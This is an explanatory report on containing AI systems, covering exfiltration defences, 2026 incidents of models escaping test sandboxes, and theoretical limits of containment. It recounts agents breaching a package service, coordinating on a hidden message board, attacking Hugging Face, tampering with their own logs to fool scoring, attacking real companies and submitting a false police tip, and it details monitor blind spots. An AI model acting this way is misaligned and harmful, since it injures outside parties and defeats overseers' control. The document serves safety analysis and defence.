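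Here C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. If the signal and the noise are equally strong, a band 1 gigahertz wide can carry 1 gigabit per second. Limiting the same band to 1 kilobit per second requires noise about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. Defenders can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and add noise with jammers. According to MIRI, tests suggest that some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion across a wide range of frequencies.

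MIRI's proposal is meant for inspectors who check whether a country is keeping to an international agreement on AI. They can tolerate a leak of a few kilobits per second, because sending out the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years. A company trying to protect its passwords could not accept that much leakage. MIRI estimates that the parts for this defence would cost less than 1 percent as much as the computing cluster, though the figure is rough and based on three weeks of research.

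### What an air gap costs a developer

How burdensome an air gap is depends largely on how often the system inside has to change. An organisation that only uses a finished model can copy it onto isolated machines and leave it there. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for this in *Securing Intelligence*, citing concerns about privacy and control over data.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes running finished models in special buildings fitted with data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. RAND considers the technology ready, but accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the buildings unsuitable for most purposes. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

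An AI developer has a harder problem, because its researchers change their software constantly, bring in new data and use large clusters of chips, sometimes at several sites. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what an air gap would mean for such a company. The standard, still a preliminary draft, is meant to protect against the most capable state attackers, who might have the equivalent of 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion for a single operation.

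The company's whole development network would have no outside connections. Within it, systems that use the weights directly would sit in "weight enclaves", where programmers could not write and try out code interactively. Every program would have to pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before running there. AI models could still design and run experiments, but only in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network.

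Data from outside would wait in a separate staging area for automated screening, and people would review at least a sample of what the screening flagged. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no available method reliably detects material that a sophisticated attacker has designed to compromise an AI system. An air-gapped system therefore remains partly exposed to such material, and a developer that needs fresh training data will bring in outside data often.

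The physical rules are also strict. The secure areas would have radio shielding and no wireless devices, and at least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present whenever anyone was inside. Manufacturers would have to build new protections into their chips, which takes years, so the draft concentrates on work that has to start now for companies to have the option of this level of security by 2028 or 2029.

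The biggest drawback of isolation may be that it limits distributed training. Each enclave would have to fit inside one facility, with no direct network connection to any other enclave, and large transfers of data between them would travel on encrypted disks. Training a single model usually requires groups of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, so training across several sites might become impossible. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could synchronise once a day using disks carried between them, but they list this among their unresolved questions.

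### Limiting how much leaves the building

A developer that cannot accept an air gap can still limit how much data leaves the data centre where it keeps the weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) describes a version of this. Emails and source code are small enough to slip out unnoticed, but weights are so large that an upload limit might stop even a thief who controls every server inside. As Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network.

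Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind, which it described as somewhat experimental. To set them up, the company had to work out how data was leaving its systems. It expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult for a thief to remove the model weights before anyone noticed, and said it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks.

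The SL5 draft calls for hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave a weight enclave, even inside the air-gapped network. The cap would hold even if nobody detected the theft, but it works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. To reduce that output, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending out only a high-level plan for a less capable model to carry out.

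A popular model may still produce too much text. For example, a model with 1 terabyte of weights might generate 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) over its lifetime. At about 17 bits per token, that is roughly 42 terabytes of uncompressed text. Redwood proposes keeping copies of a weaker model both inside and outside the secure area. The outside copy can predict much of the text, so the inside system sends only the information needed to correct its predictions. In Redwood's optimistic case, each token takes 0.1 bits and the total falls to 250 gigabytes, well below the size of the weights.

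Measured results are less favourable. Rinberg and colleagues compressed chat text to about a tenth of its original size without losing any information, which would leave about 4 terabytes in this example. Asking the model to rewrite its answers to mathematics problems concisely reduced them to between 3 and 4 percent of their original size, which would leave about 1.5 terabytes. Both totals are larger than the weights, and a thief could compress the weights too.

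The limit is still useful, because a thief would probably have to hide the stolen data in real answers and could use only a fraction of the traffic. The Redwood author, who is not a security expert, guessed that upload limits had a 25 percent chance of cheaply preventing all theft that did not involve breaking into the building, and a 60 percent chance of at least being a useful line of defence.

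Rinberg and colleagues also tried a far tighter limit. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempted each problem and then asked a larger model, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits had to leave the larger model. Haiku then solved some of the problems that Opus could solve and it at first could not: 23 to 72 percent of them on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones.

The ten bits account for only part of this result, however. When Haiku answered its own questions, it still solved 19 to 67 percent on the easier tests and about 7 to 36 percent on the harder ones. Opus could also see the correct solutions, which it would not have in normal use. A company that confined its best model to yes-or-no answers would therefore lose most of the model's benefit, at least with this method.

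A developer can also check whether a model's answers contain hidden data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that companies serving models to the public often must send out hundreds of gigabytes a day. A thief who controls a server could hide the model's weights in ordinary answers by altering the choice of words.

Their defence runs the model again on a separate, trusted computer. A model picks each word partly at random, but if the second run uses the same random numbers, it should choose nearly the same words. Small numerical differences between machines explain some mismatches, and the method estimates how likely each one is. A thief who wants to avoid detection can then alter very little. With one open model of 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to less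 than 0.5 percent. At that rate, stealing a terabyte would take more than 200 days instead of about one. This delay gives the company time to respond, and the stolen model may be out of date before the thief has all of it.

The check is designed to catch tampering with the software that runs the model. If the model itself leaks information through the words it would normally choose, the second run produces the same words and the check detects nothing.

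## The 2026 cases of models leaving their test environments

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computers during tests. Most of the tests measured how well a model could attack computer systems. To find out what the models could do, OpenAI and Anthropic ran theirs without some of the safeguards in their public products, so they relied heavily on isolation.

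The known cases fall into three kinds. In some, the model broke through a boundary that was working. In others, somebody had set up the boundary wrongly and left the model with open access to the internet. In the rest, a developer or tester had deliberately allowed a connection, and the model used it for something nobody had approved.

### From a missing file to Hugging Face

The largest case ended in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it grew out of training runs in May.

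OpenAI ran its agents' commands in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access. The agents needed packages, so the sandboxes could connect to Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages. OpenAI adds in its technical report on the case that many sandboxes logged in to Artifactory with the same credentials.

On May 8, an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried and failed to make the package service fetch them. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Agents in other sandboxes found such notes and began to add their own, which made the package service what Lampson called a storage channel. They did not need to exploit a software flaw, because the shared credentials already let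 them store files.

By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the open internet, partly with help from the notes. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access it should not have had. The leaders who handled the first security incident, in July, still did not know the board existed.

In June, agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task requires the agent to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. On June 26, agents in one of these tests gained administrator access to the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff who responded traced the activity correctly to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board and as a route into the network. However, the on-call staff advised that the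 test did not have to stop.

Late on July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credentials, blocked the flaws it had found and restarted the tests on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, agents got onto the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

On July 9, an agent looking for ExploitGym solutions broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and the agents used it as a base. The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. They went from one compromised server process to administrator-level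 access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network, and on July 19 they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. An alert that day about unusual credential use led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. Staff linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, nearly eight weeks after agents first reached the internet without permission.

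### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had participated on the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never appeared on the board. The attack spread quickly among those that did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined.

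Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. These 198 tasks are 22 percent of the total, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board if it let them work longer. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents.

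Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flags without doing the tasks. They held back from submitting them because the published description of ExploitGym mentions a second check, on how the agent obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not include that check, so the flags would have earned the agents their test score. Instead, they attacked a real company, Hugging Face, in pursuit of that score. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions.

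One agent declined to take part, writing that the intrusion was "clearly unethical". Another agent hesitated because it had no authority to harm a real company, but carried on after a different agent posted "GO" on the board.

The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own commands, again to fool the scoring. Wijk and colleagues found altered records in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, and all the alterations were small trials. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. The difference matters because a monitor is of limited use if the agent can edit the logs it relies on.

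OpenAI limited the outside investigation to June 26 through July 13, which left out the events in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was also out of scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they marked. There was so much material that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. The investigation still provides good independent evidence of how the agents under investigation behaved, but the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone, though it is unfavourable to the company.

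### Why OpenAI did not stop it sooner

The package service undid much of the isolation that the sandboxes provided. Each sandbox separated its agent from the others, but all the agents could use the same service, which was connected to the internet. In terms of Lampson's transitivity rule, OpenAI had trusted the service instead of confining it, but the service had flaws that the agents could find.

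On July 9, an agent took over the virtual machine containing its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package service instead.

OpenAI also had no automated monitors reading the models' written reasoning in these evaluations, although it already used such monitors in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made this estimate in hindsight, with monitors it had improved after it knew what to look for. The evaluations also lacked the instructions and control software of OpenAI's public products. In a later test, those instructions and software made attacks on outside infrastructure over 100 times rarer.

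Even without that monitor, staff could have intervened after the observation in late May, the alarm on June 27 or the crash on July 4. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company has since written stricter rules about who must stop a run and when.

### An escape that the testers asked for

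A few months earlier, Anthropic had reported a more controlled sandbox escape. Testers put an early version of Claude Mythos in an isolated environment and told it to try to get out. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* reports that the model escaped using what Anthropic called a "moderately sophisticated" exploit and sent a message to the researcher in charge, who was in a park at the time.

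Testers had told the model to escape, so the escape is evidence of ability more than of any tendency to escape. The model then posted details of its success on several hard-to-find public websites without being asked, which is harder to excuse. Testers who tell a model to escape also have to plan for what it does afterward.

### Tests that left the internet open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The runs used test environments from Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates models' cybersecurity abilities. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and find a flag. Claude was told it had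 no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four of the runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target, so it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it did not stop.

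In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

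Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it because nobody had realised those runs also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as severe as these.

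Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude's reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said. Researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from several points and edited the evidence available to the model. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly behaved as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's good behaviour also turned out to be partly luck, since it continued its attack in most of the reruns.

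Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models: biased reasoning that led them to explain away evidence that a target was real, and a reckless willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The two conclusions are compatible because the open connection let the models' faults affect real companies.

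Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Outside testers who run its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor the model as it works. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. This last change takes little effort and seems sensible, because a false statement that there was no internet gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

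In a case that looks similar, Google's Gemini model found public information online and guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test run by Irregular in May. It got into one of the sites by repeatedly guessing passwords, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes the incident to a misconfiguration by the testing partner.

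Google did not disclose that Gemini had got into three real companies' sites during a test until The Wall Street Journal contacted it four months later. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that the company called this "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment because the model stopped in all three cases. "In this case, the model acted appropriately," said Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering. That may be right, but Anthropic's first explanation was similar and did not hold up under closer examination.

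Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing before release. *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Geller, 2026) traces Google's incident to the same defects in the testing environment that had affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Irregular was reportedly involved in incidents at all four companies. (The one at OpenAI is apparently separate from the Hugging Face attack, which started on OpenAI's own infrastructure.) The four incidents may therefore stem largely from one supplier's mistake, which none of its customers caught, rather than from four independent failures.

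### Connections that somebody had allowed

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic points out, so the model went beyond its task without any boundary failing.

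Something similar had happened in May, in training runs that OpenAI had given internet access through a service with central controls. On May 26, agents in those runs found six publicly visible Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository and then a relay for further web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July attack, but its agents were already using other people's Hugging Face accounts six weeks before it.

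The most varied examples come from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9. During tests and everyday work inside the company, Claude had:

- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website;
- worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
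- used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-reading tool.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States, and Anthropic briefed the White House. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, which it cannot have done.

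Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than its earlier ones and their real-world impact minimal. They are in some ways more awkward for containment, though, because they involved a web-reading tool and an online form, the kind of access that ordinary office work requires. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic could hardly do the same for customers who use Claude to read websites.

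OpenAI had another incident in late September, after it had tightened its controls. According to Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, OpenAI paused further reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest internal model because an agent had contacted an outside chatbot through the system that computers use to look up internet addresses. Whether this counts as a misused permission or a badly set boundary depends on whether OpenAI meant to allow address lookups from the sandbox.

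### Ordinary engineering errors, or a failure of containment?

People disagree about whether these cases were plain engineering errors, which competent staff can fix, or evidence that containment itself fails. A reasonable way to test both views is to ask what would have prevented each case.

| Case | What happened at the boundary | What would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, May to July | Agents broke it | Sandboxes with no shared service that could reach the internet, or stopping the run in June |
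| Claude Mythos escape, reported in April | The model broke it, as instructed | A stronger sandbox |
| Anthropic's four incidents, from January | Somebody had left it open | Checking the connection before the test |
| Google, May | Somebody had left it open | Checking the connection before the test |
| Meta | Somebody had apparently left it open | Checking the connection before the test |
| UK AI Security Institute, reported in August | The tester had allowed the connection | Narrower access, or a monitor able to stop the run |
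| Anthropic's October cases | The company had allowed the connection | No live web access, or a monitor able to stop the action |

The engineering explanation works well for the tests that left the internet open, because checking whether a machine can reach the internet takes no new research. It also explains much of the OpenAI case, which involved shared credentials and an alarm that no one acted on. The security firm IANS Research took this view in the title of *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, adds that OpenAI had rebuilt its package service without patching a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. On July 19, agents used a known kernel flaw to extend their control of OpenAI's systems.

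But better maintenance would not have been enough. OpenAI repaired the package service in early July, but within about a day of the tests restarting, agents got back on the internet through a flaw that had no patch. An agent that can find new flaws this quickly could escape even through a fully updated service. After July 20, OpenAI removed the package service from these research sandboxes altogether, required a minimal virtual machine for each workload, and initially blocked all outgoing traffic.

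That response also counts against the claim that containment inherently fails. OpenAI could have used stricter isolation from the start, but chose a weaker form because the agents needed packages. The evidence that models can break a working boundary consists of two cases. In one of them the model had been instructed to do so, and neither involved an air gap. Anthropic reviewed recent evaluations in its own sandboxes and found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. This is mildly reassuring, although the review covers only one company's tests and depends on monitors that might have missed something.

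Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the outside investigators, makes a more defensible claim than either of these. It calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. Accepting that doesn't require believing that all containment is hopeless. The agents were so good at hacking that a design that might have been adequate a year or two earlier was no longer enough.

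Small errors matter so much in this setting because Anthropic runs so many tests. Six of 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500, and four of the six involved the same exercise. A company that ran a few hundred tests would probably never see such behaviour. At Anthropic's volume, rare behaviour should be expected regularly, and a single open connection can then be enough for it to cause harm.

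There may also be cases that no one has found yet. Anthropic's January incident was discovered only in August, during a second search. Green notes that outside investigators keep finding traces of agent activity on public websites.

Neither lesson applies to the cases with permitted connections. In those cases the boundary worked as configured, and better sandbox engineering would not have distinguished a truthful web form submission from a false one. Doing so requires judging the action itself, which in practice means using a monitor. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on its earlier incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

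## Whether containment can hold against a more capable system, and whether it is enough

Engineers could identify fixes for most of the 2026 failures. But a system much more capable than its guards might escape any box they could build, or they might contain it only by making it useless. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar argument in 2010, and a group of computer scientists later published a proof that, in their view, rules out containment in principle. Mustafa Suleyman, by contrast, thinks developers have to get containment right before their other safety work can matter much.

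### Chalmers's leakproof box

Chalmers was writing about the singularity, the idea that machines might design ever more capable machines. People would watch the AI systems in his simulated worlds and decide which were safe to let out. He concluded that a completely leakproof box of this kind is impossible, or at least pointless, for roughly these reasons:

1. A box is leakproof only if nothing inside it affects anyone outside.
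2. A system is useful or interesting to people only if it affects them. At the very least, they have to observe it.
3. Observing the system lets information out of the box.
4. So people cannot have both a leakproof box and any benefit from the system inside.

The argument is hard to fault, but it shows only that a useful box leaks a little, as Lampson's confined program did through the customer's bill, not that the leak is dangerous. Chalmers himself wrote that there are degrees of leakiness, and he expected people to have some control over what came out.

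Chalmers thought that if a system more intelligent than people took an interest in its observers, they could not keep it from learning about them, and it could then use any means of communication to get out. To do so, it would have to know or work out enough about people to influence them, and its output would have to be rich enough to carry that influence. A developer could try to keep the system from gaining that knowledge or limit its output.

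Chalmers suggested starting with a simulated world that contains nothing about human psychology or the physical surroundings of the computer. At first, nobody would communicate with the systems inside. Leaks might still happen eventually, but they would take time, giving people a chance to react.

This precaution comes too late for today's language models, which learn from an enormous amount of text that people wrote, much of it about people and some of it about how to contain AI. A developer could train a different kind of system on chemical structures or mathematical statements alone, and it might be extremely good at its one subject. Its tasks would still reveal something about what its makers want, and shortcuts in a simulation might reveal something about their computers. Chalmers also cautioned that a system with no interest in anything beyond its immediate environment may not be the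 most intelligent kind.

The other approach is to ask only narrow questions. A system that answers *n* yes-or-no questions can send at most 2ⁿ different messages, so ten answers allow 1,024. It would be difficult to persuade anyone to do anything with so few. But ten answers are also not much help, as the experiment with Claude Haiku and Claude Opus suggested.

Questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check look more promising. Suppose people ask a system for the prime factors of a very large number, in ascending order. A short program can multiply the factors and confirm that each one is prime. Because only one answer is correct, the system can't hide a message in how it phrases the answer. It can choose only whether to answer correctly, which conveys at most one bit. A fixed delay before anyone sees the result would remove any signal in the timing. A mathematical proof is also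 easy to check if the system writes it in a suitable formal language, but the system could write the same proof in many ways, and its choice among them could carry information.

Nobody can check an economic policy or a plan for ending a war this way. So some contained systems could be both useful and fairly safe, but it isn't clear how much of what people want from AI such systems could provide.

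In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) describes a series of very capable systems, each built for a specific domain. He argues that they would be easier to align and contain than one unlimited system, and he is betting that they could provide large benefits. His main example is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, which solved 85 percent of the difficult cases published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He says human doctors solve about 20 percent at best.

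A diagnosis is a fairly narrow answer, so the example supports him up to a point. But Microsoft's MAI-DxO produces it by coordinating general-purpose language models, which contain a great deal of information about people. A doctor who could not have solved the case may also have trouble checking the diagnosis.

### A proof that no procedure can recognise every harmful program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that containment could not be guaranteed even if programmers could write a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. They attribute this to a limit on what any computer can work out.

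The limit comes from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input.

Suppose a program called Halt could always determine correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could use it to write a second program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of Halt's answer. That makes Halt wrong about Contrary, so no such program can exist.

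Alfonseca and colleagues use a method called reduction, which means showing that a solution to a new problem would also solve an old one that is known to have no solution. Their proof takes five steps:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly determines whether running program R on input D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in complete isolation. If T stops, HaltHarm then carries out an action called HarmHumans, which takes a finite time and definitely harms somebody.
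3. T cannot harm anyone by itself, because it is isolated. So HaltHarm harms people if T stops on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm, without running HaltHarm. If the answer is "harmful", T stops. If the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.
5. This would solve the halting problem for every program and every input, which is impossible. So the procedure Harm cannot exist.

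They then define control as allowing a program to run if and only if it will not harm people. Anyone with such a procedure could sort harmful programs from harmless ones by noting which it allowed. No procedure can do that sorting, so perfect control is impossible too.

The proof is correct, but it uses no facts about intelligence. By Rice's theorem, a related result, no procedure can determine for every program whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of checking whether a program accepts exactly one password. They also acknowledge that people already run billions of programs on connected machines with no formal guarantee of safety. To apply the proof to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, that its input could be as complex as the state of the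 world, and that it would have at least one harmful action available. Many programs that nobody considers superintelligent nearly meet those conditions.

### What the proof leaves open

A proof that no method works for every program does not rule out a method that works for a particular one. A program that prints the date and stops is plainly harmless, and programmers have proved much more complicated programs correct.

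The paper uses the example of a busy beaver, a very simple imaginary computer that writes the most symbols possible for its number of internal states before stopping. The record for five states was 4,098 symbols, written in 47,176,870 steps. In 2016, there were still about 40 five-state machines that people believed would run forever but couldn't prove would. By 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge had settled all the remaining cases, and its computer-checked proof confirmed that the record was the maximum. There is still no general method for deciding whether a machine will stop. The five-state result is only mildly reassuring, because a model with billions of weights is far more complicated than any five-state machine.

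The theorem also depends on letting programs run without a time limit. If a container stops every program after a million steps, running T in isolation for a million steps shows whether it finishes within the limit. Real computers also have limited memory. In practice, it is harder to determine whether an action harms people, because that depends on the outside world, which nobody can simulate accurately.

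A container could also block any program it cannot check. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control procedure to stop all harmful programs and allow all harmless ones. Lampson's rule for leaks required only the equivalent of the first half. A checker that meets his standard can label a program "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and the container runs only programs labeled "safe". If the checker never lets a harmful program through, the theorem implies that it must reject some harmless ones, but the people outside stay safe.

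Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this. They note that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified, works only for restricted kinds of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They think these restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligent machine, because people want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. This is a fair objection to verifying the machine itself, and to a container that refuses too much. Chalmers's argument involves the same trade-off, since a container that refused everything would be perfectly safe but useless.

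But isolation can work without predicting what the system inside will do. A computer with no network connection cannot send an email, however capable its software is. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the same fact in the third step of their proof, where T is harmless because it is isolated. Their proof therefore counts against containment that requires examining every possible program and deciding which to release, but it has little bearing on isolation itself. Real barriers do have flaws and openings, and mathematics can help with at least some of them.

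### Proving the boundary safe instead of the model

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, propose verifying the agent framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions in the outside world. Unlike the model, the framework is ordinary code, so programmers can write down what it should do and prove that it does it. They compare this approach to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when the active controls fail, whatever the cause.

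The method requires a typed action interface, meaning a fixed list of the kinds of action the model may request and the details each request must include. The coding agent that fixes the accounting program might have three kinds:

- read a file, with the file's name;
- install a package, with the package's name and version;
- submit a repair, with the new code.

The policy might let the agent read files only in the project folder and install only approved packages. If the agent requests anything else, the framework does nothing.

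The proof treats the model as a source of arbitrary requests. Moon and Varshney use Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about programs, and represent the model as a procedure with no contents that might return any action on the list. The proof then has to work for every possible sequence of actions, so a model could not get around it by being more intelligent, or by behaving well in tests and badly afterwards.

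More formally, each step starts in a state *s*. The model requests an action *a*, the framework produces an outside effect *e*, and the system moves to a new state *s′*. The policy is a condition, written Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*), that is true when the step is acceptable. The argument uses both a simplified model of the framework and a detailed one, and has four parts:

1. In the simplified model, every step satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI requests.
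2. The simplified and detailed models start in matching states.
3. If their states match, then for any step the detailed model can take, the simplified one can take a step with the same action, a matching effect and a matching new state.
4. Whenever the simplified step satisfies its version of the policy, the matching detailed step satisfies the real one.

Because the initial states match, applying the third part repeatedly shows that every possible run of the detailed model has a matching run of the simplified one. By the first part, all the simplified steps are safe, so by the fourth part all the detailed ones are too. Dafny checks the proof and generates the working Python code from the verified version.

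Moon and Varshney did this for PocketFlow, a deliberately small agent framework. As far as they know, theirs is the first proof of this kind for an agent framework. AI models wrote much of the specification and proof, through a process designed to prevent specifications that merely restate what the code does. The result is an advance on testing, which can cover only the cases somebody tries. But it is not yet clear how well the method works on the much larger frameworks that companies use.

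The guarantee covers only effects that pass through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney assume that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world, a condition they call effect exclusivity. People also have to trust the policy, the description of how the detailed model's effects correspond to real ones, Dafny itself and a small piece of code that connects the AI to the framework. For the coding agent, the limits would work out roughly like this:

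| What the agent does | Does the proof rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Requests a package that the policy forbids | Yes |
| Sends files to a stranger's account at an approved address | Only if the policy also restricts the account |
| Exploits a flaw in the package service through a permitted request | No |
| Exploits a flaw in Python, the operating system or the processor | No |
| Submits a repair with a deliberate mistake in it | No |

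The second row resembles what happened with Claude Cowork, and the third resembles how OpenAI's agents got out. Moon and Varshney recommend a sandbox underneath the verified framework to cover flaws at the lower levels. They do not claim to cover properties of content, such as whether an answer is truthful.

Coding agents pose a further problem, because most can run commands and write programs. If the list of actions includes "run this program", the framework would have to work out in advance what any program would do, a problem that Alfonseca and colleagues showed has no general solution. It could permit only programs it can check, which would make the agent much less useful. Or it could run the program inside a sandbox, but then the sandbox itself has to contain the program. The framework's proof is most useful where a short list of actions is enough, as it might be for an agent that books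 appointments or handles refunds.

### Suleyman's case for containment first

In a post on X quoted in the article *Microsoft AI CEO*, Suleyman wrote, "You can't steer something you can't control." He added that without containment first, alignment is "the equivalent of asking nicely". In his 2025 essay, he used "contain" to mean secure and control a system, and "align" to mean make it care enough about people not to harm them.

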